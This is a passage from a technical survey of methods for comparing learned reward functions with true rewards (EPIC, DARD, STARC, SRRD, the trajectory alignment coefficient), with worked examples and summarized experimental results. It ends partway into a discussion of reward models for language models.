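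E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The three averages are the mean reward for leaving s′, the mean reward for leaving s, and the mean reward overall. Shaping raises the reward for entering a state with a high potential and lowers the reward for leaving it. The mean reward for leaving a state therefore depends on its potential, and the formula uses this to cancel the shaping.

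For example, suppose a robot can be in a hall or a charging room, and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the charging room. With γ = 0.9, give the hall a potential of 0 and the charging room a potential of 2. The shaped rewards look quite different from the original ones, but the canonical values are the same:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
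| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to charging room | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Charging room to hall | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Charging room to charging room | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The second row for the shaped reward can be checked from the mean rewards, which are 1.4 for leaving the hall, −0.6 for leaving the charging room and 0.4 overall. The canonical value is 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The researcher then chooses a *coverage distribution*, which specifies the transitions on which to compare the two rewards and how often each transition occurs. The program calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards' canonical values over these transitions. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change ρ.

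Finally, the program converts the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect positive correlation gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. In the charging example, the canonical values are identical, so the distance is 0. Without the first stage, correlating the raw rewards over the four steps would give a ρ of 0.81 and a distance of 0.31, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

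Gleave and colleagues tried two other measures. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes, which summarizes the plots by Ibarz and colleagues in a single number. Shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on where the episode starts, so this measure can fail when starting points vary. On a task where an agent moves along a line, the measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The second measure searches all the rewards equivalent to one reward for the closest match to another. The search often failed to find the best match, and it took several times as long as EPIC.

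### Path and Cliff

EPIC can detect a difference that the rollout method would miss. Gleave and colleagues designed two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which goes along the middle row, so a policy trained on either would get a perfect score under the other.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The difference matters if the floor is slippery, because Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off one side of the middle row. When slips are likely enough, its optimal policy takes the top row instead, for a penalty of 1. Considering only these two penalties, the detour is worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds a quarter.

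The distance shows that the two rewards differ, but not where or when the difference would matter. A developer who saw only the distance of 0.27 would not know that the agent is safe on a dry floor but in danger on a wet one.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits policy regret, here the true return lost by following the learned reward's optimal policy instead of the true reward's:

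policy regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward's values, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the two optimal policies. At every time step, each transition may be at most K times as frequent under either policy as in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient plays a similar role for comparisons between trajectories.

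The theorem holds for any environment with the same states and actions, including those in which nobody has tested an agent. The rollout method measures policy regret only in the environment where the policy runs.

The limit is very loose, however. In a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves, where every reward is 1 or −1, K can be as high as 1,024 if the coverage distribution gives equal weight to all 1,024 combinations of square, move and next square. With γ = 0.9, the limit on policy regret is then 163,840 times the distance. Regret in this task cannot exceed 20, so the limit is informative only if the distance is below about 0.0001. Covering just the 64 transitions that can happen reduces K to 64 and raises this threshold to about 0.002. But Skalse and colleagues warn that some of the theoretical results fail if the researcher removes shaping with one distribution of transitions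 and calculates the correlation with another.

The learned rewards in Gleave and colleagues' experiments all had distances above 0.02. The theorem shows that policy regret goes to zero as the distance does, but how much regret to expect at a distance of 0.05 has to be found by experiment.

The guarantee also works in only one direction, since a large distance doesn't imply a large policy regret. For example, if every action sends the agent to a random state, all policies earn the same return, so the regret is zero whichever reward the agent is trained on.

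### Four learned rewards in a maze

In the main experiment, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for this maze, all from data that a program generated with the true reward:

- **Regression.** The program reported the true reward of each transition, and the researchers fitted a reward to these numbers.
- **Preferences.** The program compared clips of five steps. Training used five million time steps, enough for half a million comparisons, which is far more than people could answer.
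- **Demonstrations (two versions).** The researchers used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward together with a policy that imitates an expert. In one version the reward depends only on the state, and in the other it also depends on the action.

They added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to make the distance fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

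For each reward, they measured the EPIC distance to the true reward under several coverage distributions. They also trained new policies on it, with nine runs in the original maze and nine in a second maze with the wall in a different place, and measured their true returns:

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixed behaviour | True return, original maze | True return, second maze |
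|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a small distance led to a high return in both mazes. The second maze is the better test, because a policy trained in the original maze would run into the moved wall. The researchers calculated the distances from behaviour in the original maze, and these distances correctly predicted which rewards would train good policies in the second.

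The two rewards learned from demonstrations also show why a good agent is weak evidence for a good reward. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Both rewards would have passed a test based on rollouts of those policies, but new policies trained on these rewards failed badly. McKinney and colleagues later found the same kind of failure with rewards learned from preferences.

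The distance was less informative among rewards of similar quality. The regression reward had a smaller distance than the preference reward, but the preference reward did better in the second maze. It also did better there than the true reward, by more than the uncertainty in the runs. Mirage and the second demonstration reward both failed and trained almost equally bad policies, although their distances under mixed behaviour were 0.397 and 0.894.

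### Choosing which transitions to compare

The distance for Mirage depends heavily on the coverage distribution. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches the misleading spot, so the distance under random behaviour was 0.017. This would rank Mirage best of the five candidates, though policies trained on it were among the worst. The distance fell to 0.00005 when the coverage distribution came from an expert's behaviour, because an expert goes directly to the goal.

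The mixed distribution came from an agent that had a 5 per cent chance at each step of switching between expert and random behaviour. Its expert steps took it around the wall and its random steps took it away from the goal, so it reached the misleading spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

The researchers knew where the misleading spot was, but a developer with an unfamiliar learned reward would have to hope that the coverage distribution included it. The rollout method did better in this case because an agent trained on Mirage learns to go to the spot.

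The four learned rewards ranked in the same order under random, expert and mixed behaviour, but the order changed when the researchers confined the random agent to a small square that excluded the goal. One of the demonstration rewards then had a distance of 0.558 and the regression reward 0.705, reversing their true order. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions, but not impossible ones such as jumps across the maze.

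Two papers from 2026 used EPIC to evaluate rewards from newer methods and got different results. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned models that judge an agent's progress from images. Fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment, and agents trained on the resulting rewards also performed better.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) instead studied four methods that revise a reward over several rounds. Policies trained on the revised rewards performed better, but the rewards came no closer to the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation across tasks between EPIC distance and policy score was −0.08 for one set of robot tasks and +0.08 for another.

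This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a reward can be far from the true one and still train a good policy. The coverage distribution may also have contributed, because its transitions came only from competent policies. Such policies rarely make the clumsy moves that a new agent makes, so the distance gave little weight to whether a reward helps an agent early in training. A distance of this kind may be almost useless for choosing a reward to train one agent.

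### Avoiding impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC needs the average reward for going from a state to every other state, including those that no single move can reach. This causes no trouble if both rewards are formulas, but a learned reward is a neural network fitted to transitions that happened. For example, the reward it gives a household robot for jumping across a room in a single step is arbitrary, because the data contained nothing like it.

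Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* with a reward that was correct for every possible transition but random for impossible ones. Policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the true reward, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 in one task and 0.53 in another.

Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

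C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The first two averages therefore include only possible transitions. The last average can still pair states that no single move connects, but those states are close together, so the transitions are similar to real ones. The program then correlates the results as before.

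Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, and on Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm. A program supplied all the labels and preferences. These are the results for two learned rewards, with random behaviour as the coverage distribution:

| Task | Reward learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
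| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the bouncing-balls task, EPIC put both rewards about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although both trained good policies. In Reacher, it ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly in both tasks, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 in Reacher don't show how much worse the second policy was.

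The researchers confirmed the cause by fitting another reward to both possible and impossible transitions. In the bouncing-balls task, this reduced the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014. But they had chosen the inputs for that task so that impossible transitions would cause trouble. One input was the squared distance between the agent's successive positions, which becomes huge when the agent jumps across the scene.

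DARD is less general than EPIC. It assumes that the environment will work the same way when the agent is in use, so it can't reveal problems that would arise on a slippery floor if its model describes a dry one. It also needs neighbouring transitions to have clearly different rewards. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, all the transitions it compares have nearly the same reward, and small errors in the learned reward outweigh the real differences between them. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze where EPIC had worked well.

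Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's last average depends on s and s′ jointly, which a shaping term can't do, so the transformed reward may not rank policies as the original did. Nobody had proved that a small DARD distance limits policy regret. They also constructed an environment in which DARD gives a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions, although it was designed to avoid this problem.

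### STARC and the range of returns

Skalse and colleagues also criticized EPIC's guarantee for measuring lost return against the size of the reward's values, ‖R‖, rather than against the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. Suppose the best policy in a task earns 1 and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 0.1 has lost 90% of that gap, but if some of the reward's values are in the hundreds, the loss is small relative to ‖R‖ and the guarantee allows it.

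This can happen when large values belong to transitions that never occur. Suppose that, after shaping is removed, a tenth of the transitions in the coverage distribution are impossible, and both rewards give them the same values, 100 and −100 equally often. On the possible transitions, the values are 1 and −1, and the two rewards always have opposite signs. The correlation is still 0.998, so the EPIC distance is only 0.03, even though the rewards disagree on every possible transition.

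Their own distances, *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) metrics, form a family. Each one first removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π, such as random movement, and calculate:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the return from following π from state s under the reward R, and E averages over the next states the action might lead to. The result measures how much better the action is than what π would usually do in that state. The program then divides these numbers by their overall size to remove differences of scale, and measures the distance between the two standardized rewards.

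The earlier choice was between a safe 0 and a gamble that averages 0.5. The gamble pays 11 or −10 under one reward and 1 or 0 under the other. If π picks each option half the time, V is 0.25 under both rewards. The standardization then gives 0.25 for gambling and −0.25 for playing safe under both, so their STARC distance is 0. EPIC doesn't average over outcomes, so it gives the two rewards a positive distance.

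That is a fault in EPIC only if the odds are sure to stay even, in which case the two rewards are interchangeable. If the odds get worse, the two rewards can favour opposite choices, and a distance of 0 would be misleading. Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can calculate the STARC distance for the environment where the agent will work, but this helps only if the developer knows that environment in advance.

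They prove two properties for every STARC metric in a finite environment. The first, *soundness*, limits the harm that a small distance allows. Suppose someone replaces policy 1 with policy 2 because the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly. Then:

true return lost ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

U is a constant that depends on the environment and the metric but not on the rewards. For example, if U is 2, true returns range from 0 to 10, and the distance is 0.05, the change can't lower the true return by more than 1. The policies don't have to be optimal, so the guarantee also covers training that stops early.

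The second property, *completeness*, rules out false alarms. For some positive constant L, there is always a change of policy that the learned reward recommends but that lowers the true return by at least L times the distance times the range of true returns. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.4 in the same task, some recommended change loses at least 2. EPIC has neither property. Any two distances that have both can differ by at most a constant factor, so Skalse and colleagues argue that we should not expect to improve much on STARC.

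### Random decision problems

A constant factor can still matter in practice, so Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures made by combining different ways of removing shaping, rescaling and measuring distance. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and random rewards for each environment. They then calculated how well each measure correlated, across 49,152 pairs of rewards, with the policy regret between the two rewards' optimal policies.

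The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. It was 0.856 for the STARC metric whose remaining steps are the same as EPIC's, and 0.873 for a version that uses absolute instead of squared differences. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in policy regret that a straight line would explain, which is 61 per cent for EPIC and 73 to 76 per cent for the two STARC metrics.

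The way rewards are rescaled and compared can matter as much as the method for removing shaping. When the researchers kept EPIC's method for removing shaping but rescaled and compared the rewards by their largest values, the correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052. STARC's standardization beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations they tried.

This test used no human preferences. Random rewards also differ from each other everywhere, whereas a learned reward may match the true one on most transitions and be badly wrong on a few, as Mirage was. The environments were also small enough for a program to calculate every distance exactly.

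In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher for four rewards that they had written themselves:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated STARC distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
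| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but a pair with a real distance of 0 got an estimate of 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that random errors accumulate instead of cancelling because the calculation adds up absolute differences. They consider the estimates good enough for ranking rewards, but an estimate of 0.90 could come from a perfect reward, so the estimates can't be used to decide whether a single reward is safe to use. The guarantees apply to the exact distance, which nobody could calculate here.

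### When most transitions are missing

Sampling causes a different problem for EPIC and DARD. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study the case where researchers have only a sample of recorded rewards and can't look up the rest.

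EPIC's averages then lack most of their terms, and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-state example in which they added random shaping to a reward 1,000 times. The canonical value of a given transition should be the same every time, and it was when all transitions were available. Its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77 per cent missing.

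Their *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) averages over only the transitions in the sample. The states that follow s, the states that follow s′ and the states in the rest of the sample can then have different average potentials, so some shaping would remain. The formula has four extra averages to cancel this shaping. Two of them may also need transitions that are missing from the sample, but the researchers chose them so that the sample will usually contain at least some of the transitions they need.

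Each method has a proven upper limit on the shaping it can leave behind, relative to the largest possible canonical value. If the potentials are as large as the rewards, the limits are 100 per cent for EPIC, 67 per cent for DARD and 33 per cent for SRRD. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that the sample includes almost all the transitions that the environment's rules allow.

In experiments on a 20 by 20 grid and a version of the bouncing-balls task, the researchers drew samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it. The true distance between the two is 0. With small samples, SRRD came closest to 0. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation that doesn't try to remove shaping.

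They also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward had come from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and type of reward, and more accurate than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II game scores as the rewards, for example, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 for EPIC and 69.5 for DARD. These results show that SRRD can be used to tell agents apart, but not that it predicts policy regret.

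Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation it requires. Its standardization needs V, the return of a fixed policy from every state, and estimating V in a large environment means training a neural network. They consider this contradictory because a direct comparison is meant to avoid that kind of repeated computation, and evaluating a policy can take about as much work as learning one.

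The objection is fair as far as computation goes, because V depends on the reward and the program has to estimate it again for every reward it compares. But estimating the return of a fixed policy avoids the rollout method's false negatives, which come from failing to find a good policy. With the researchers' sampling method, SRRD's computation grows with the square of the number of state–action pairs in its averages, while EPIC's main computation usually grows only in proportion to that number.

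### Someone has to know the true reward

Each of the four distances can score a learned reward only if the researcher has the true reward. In every test of a learned reward described here, the true reward was a formula from a benchmark. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using distances on datasets that already contain true rewards, where researchers can evaluate a learned reward without training a policy. But a developer who has such a formula has little need to learn a reward from people's preferences.

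Gleave and colleagues suggest judging rewards fitted to smaller sets of human answers against a substitute for the true reward, such as a reward fitted to a very large set. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But establishing the 0.05 requires access to the true reward, which is unavailable with human preferences. A small distance then shows only that the learned reward agrees with the substitute, including any mistakes in it.

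They also suggest learning several rewards by different methods or from different data and seeing which ones lie close together. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be right because several methods have arrived at it independently. That independence can fail if the data all have the same gap. For example, the trajectories in Tien and colleagues' feeding task were one-sided, and several methods could all have learned the same wrong reward from them.

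## Scoring a reward by how it ranks trajectories

A person may be able to say which of two trajectories is better even when nobody can write down the true reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed scoring a reward function by how closely its ranking of trajectories matches a person's. The score, called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

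### Counting agreements

The person compares pairs of trajectories, and a program calculates each trajectory's return under the reward being scored. A pair is *concordant* if the person prefers the trajectory with the higher return, and *discordant* if they prefer the one with the lower return. A pair can also be tied, because the two returns are equal or because the person finds the trajectories equally good. The coefficient is:

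(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's answers. Pairs tied under both are not counted. The statistician Maurice Kendall published this formula, known as Kendall's tau-b, in 1945.

Five trajectories make ten pairs. Suppose 7 are concordant and 2 are discordant, and in the last pair the person prefers one trajectory but the learned reward gives both the same return. The coefficient is 5 / √(10 × 9) = 0.53. If the learned reward had ranked the last pair correctly, the coefficient would be 6 / 10 = 0.6.

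The person doesn't have to compare every pair. The reference ranking can also come from a second reward function, so researchers who know the true reward can use it in place of a person.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the coefficient. Adding a constant doesn't change it either if the trajectories never end or all have the same length. Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged only if both trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. On the grid with the charger, for example, the shortest route from the corner has a return of −6, and the shortest route from three moves away has −3. Under the earlier shaping by distance, both have a return of 0, so the preference for the second route becomes a tie.

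### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a game played on a 16-square grid. The agent scores a point for every step it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers presented the ranking as a domain expert's, but they had generated it from the game's score.

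Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time with only the ranking and the two reward functions, 93 per cent with the coefficients as well, and 95 per cent with the coefficients and a plot of the rankings. They also found the task easier with the coefficients, rating their workload at 2.0 out of 7 rather than 3.2.

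Most of the choices were between a reward that worked to some extent and one that failed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 points, while those trained on the better one averaged at least 29. The study used the game's score both to rank the trajectories and to evaluate the agents. It is good evidence that the coefficient helps people avoid a broken reward when the ranking is correct, but it didn't test rankings made by people.

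In the 2026 sequel, Muslimani and colleagues used human preferences and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had watched and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five practitioners saw the clips' returns under their current weights, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time in the group without the coefficient and 63 per cent in the group with it (p = 0.042).

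Because the groups are small, individual results strongly affect the averages. The first group's average comes entirely from one participant's reward, whose agents landed on the pad 99 per cent of the time, while the other four participants' agents never did. In the second group, three rewards led to success rates of at least 99 per cent, and the other three led to rates of 60, 17 and 0 per cent.

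Across both groups, the three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 all failed completely. Above 0.5, the coefficient predicted performance poorly. Agents trained on one reward with a coefficient of 0.62 always landed on the pad, while agents trained on another with 0.68 never did. The game's default reward also scored 0.62, so it ranked about 19 per cent of the pairs differently from the researcher, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

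### Training a reward to maximize the coefficient

Participants in the Lunar Lander study adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the reward. The coefficient itself is hard to maximize because it changes only when a pair switches order. They replaced it with a smooth approximation called *Soft-TAC*. If d is the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other, each pair adds this to the loss:

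1 − tanh(α·d)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. For very large α, a concordant pair adds 0 and a discordant pair adds 2, so minimizing the loss maximizes the coefficient.

Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats the largest disagreements between the learned reward and the person. If the learned reward puts the trajectory the person rejected ahead by 3, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.95, so the pair strongly influences the next adjustment. With α = 1, the slope of the Soft-TAC loss is about 0.01, so the pair has almost no influence. This helps if the person made a mistake but hurts if the learned reward is wrong. The researchers prove that wrong answers don't change which rewards are best, provided that each answer is more likely right than wrong and some reward fits all the correct answers. But the proof requires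 α to grow without limit, and their experiments used α = 1.

They compared the two losses on four tasks:

| Task | Source of preferences | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | One researcher | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Ratings by 7 people | True return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Ratings by 6 people | True return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
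| Gran Turismo, fast driving | Lap times | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo, a racing game, was statistically significant. On the other three tasks, both losses produced much worse agents than the default reward did.

The racing results also show that rewards with similar coefficients can produce different behaviour. The program learned only the weight for progress along the track, and the rest of the reward stayed fixed. The weight was about 7 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy. The coefficients were 0.97 and 0.965, but the lap times differed by seven seconds.

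In another experiment, the researchers ranked races from aggressive to timid and fitted rewards for timid driving. The Soft-TAC rewards had coefficients of about −0.27, which means they ranked more than 60 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Agents trained on them still drove timidly, averaging 1.0 collisions per race, compared with 4.4 for agents trained on the default reward. The researchers had picked the most timid policies from every training run, including those that used the default reward.

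### Scoring learned rewards against the true one

Kharyal and colleagues used the coefficient to compare their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), with four others. R4 learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by their learned returns, and adjusts the reward to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. For example, if trajectories rated 0, 1 and 2 have ranks of 1, 0 and 2, the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Of the other four methods, the earlier RbRL also learns from ratings but requires a fixed range of returns for each one, while PEBBLE, SURF and QPA learn from comparisons.

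A program supplied all the ratings and comparisons from the benchmark's reward. The table gives the coefficient between each learned reward and the benchmark's reward, followed by the agent's true return at the end of training:

| Method | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Humanoid-stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72; 737 | 0.60; 748 | 0.63; 537 |
| QPA | 0.65; 627 | 0.81; 502 | 0.15; 6 |
| SURF | 0.54; 367 | 0.84; 496 | 0.16; 5 |
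| PEBBLE | 0.47; 246 | 0.88; 464 | 0.35; 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26; 77 | 0.02; 111 | −0.01; 5 |

On walker-walk, the five methods ranked in the same order by coefficient as by return. On humanoid-stand, R4 was best by both measures, and the others barely learned the task. On cheetah-run, RbRL was worst by both measures, but the order of the other four was reversed. R4 had the lowest coefficient of the four but by far the best agent.

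The choice of trajectories may explain this reversal. Kharyal and colleagues calculated the coefficients on trajectories from training. If each method's reward was scored on its own agent's trajectories, as seems likely, the coefficients aren't directly comparable. An agent that soon learns to run well produces many trajectories of similar quality, which are hard to rank, while a slower learner produces a wider range. The returns also come from agents trained alongside the rewards, so they don't show whether a new agent trained on those rewards would succeed.

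Other researchers report the coefficient because training even one policy would take too much computation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did so for rewards learned for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In their method, a language model designs features for the reward and then compares imagined outcomes, guided by a written description of the goal. For one insulin goal, this reward had a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. For one pandemic goal, both approaches gave negative coefficients, −0.43 and −0.37.

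They argue that the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, while a policy's return tests only the trajectories that the reward ranks highest. But an agent looks for the trajectories its reward ranks highest, so errors in ranking those do the most damage. Their 500 test trajectories came from policies being trained on the true reward, and are unlikely to include the behaviour of an agent exploiting the learned reward.

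### Accuracy, single steps and weights

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it misses the same errors. The learned reward that made a feeding robot move the spoon behind the patient's head was 97.6 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.95.

Cross-entropy also depends on the predicted probabilities. If two rewards rank every pair correctly, both have a coefficient of 1. But if one scores each preferred trajectory higher by 0.1 and the other by 3, their average losses are 0.64 and 0.05. Doubling a reward changes its cross-entropy but not its coefficient.

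A *per-step rank correlation* compares how the true and learned rewards order individual states or steps. It can be perfect even when the learned reward orders trajectories wrongly. Suppose one trajectory has true rewards of 0 and 10, and another has 4 and 5. If the learned reward replaces the 10 with a 6, all four steps keep their order. But the true returns are 10 and 9, while the learned returns are 6 and 9, so the learned reward ranks the wrong trajectory higher.

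Conversely, potential shaping can reorder the steps without reordering trajectories that share a starting state. In experiments by Adikari and colleagues, the hopping robot had a higher per-step correlation than the running robot but a lower trajectory coefficient.

If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, researchers can also measure the distance between their weights. The distance is misleading unless they first put the weights on a common scale, because doubling every weight doesn't change the best behaviour. Even relative weights can differ a lot between rewards that rank trajectories similarly. In the ten Soft-TAC rewards for Lunar Lander, the weight for a safe landing was between 2 and 16 times as large as the weight for approaching the pad, yet all ten rewards had alignment coefficients between 0.81 and 0.88. The distance between the weights of neural networks means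 little, because networks with very different weights can give the same rewards.

### Which trajectories, and how much better

A coefficient describes only the trajectories being compared. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues recommended choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, they calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from small sets of such trajectories and from a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation between the small-set and large-set coefficients was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for sets of 25. A small set can therefore give much the same result as a large one if both sample the same range of behaviour.

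The coefficient may need more data to predict which trained agents people will prefer. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this with up to 400 preferences and found the coefficient reliable only above a certain number of them. Its main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help.

More data won't reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain, as in the earlier gamble. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. It would still be 1 if a crash scored −100. But if driving leads to a crash one time in ten, its average return is 4 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so driving scores higher than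 staying parked only under the first.

As with the lotteries described earlier, the coefficient can detect this difference if the person also ranks the risky drive as a whole. Most people would presumably rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The reward with a penalty of 50 then misorders one of the six pairs, and its coefficient falls to 0.67. But in the experiments described here, people and programs ranked only individual trajectories.

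## Language models scored by a stand-in for the true reward

A language model writes its response word by word, but people usually judge the response as a whole. Reward learning therefore gives each response a single score. Nobody has a formula for the true reward of a chat response, so researchers test learned rewards against a substitute, either another reward model or a set of responses already known to be right or wrong.

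### One prompt, one response, one score

In the terms used for robots and games, the prompt x is the observation, the response y is the action, and every segment is one step long. The Bradley–Terry rule still applies, with the score of the whole response, r(x, y), in place of the partial return.

Several of the 2017 assumptions no longer apply. Rewards do not have to add up over steps, and there is no discount within a response. The reward model takes the whole response as input, so its score can depend on word order. Adding a constant to the reward also becomes harmless, because it raises the scores of long and short responses equally.

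Two assumptions remain: that one fixed reward lies behind all the raters' answers, even though raters often disagree, and that people's errors follow the logistic curve. In a conversation with several turns, developers must also choose a discount factor and decide whether to treat the score as a reward or an optimal advantage.

The comparisons don't put different prompts on a common scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. If a poem scores 5 and some tax advice scores 2, the poem isn't necessarily the better response. This doesn't matter as long as the model only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

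Developers use a learned reward in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the model itself. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard objective:

average learned reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the trained policy π for moving away from the starting policy π₀. KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much π differs from π₀. If every response π gives is ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

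The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and one scores 1 higher, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other when λ = 1, and 7.4 times as often when λ = 0.5.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the assumptions about raters behind the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a fixed true score. A rater comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

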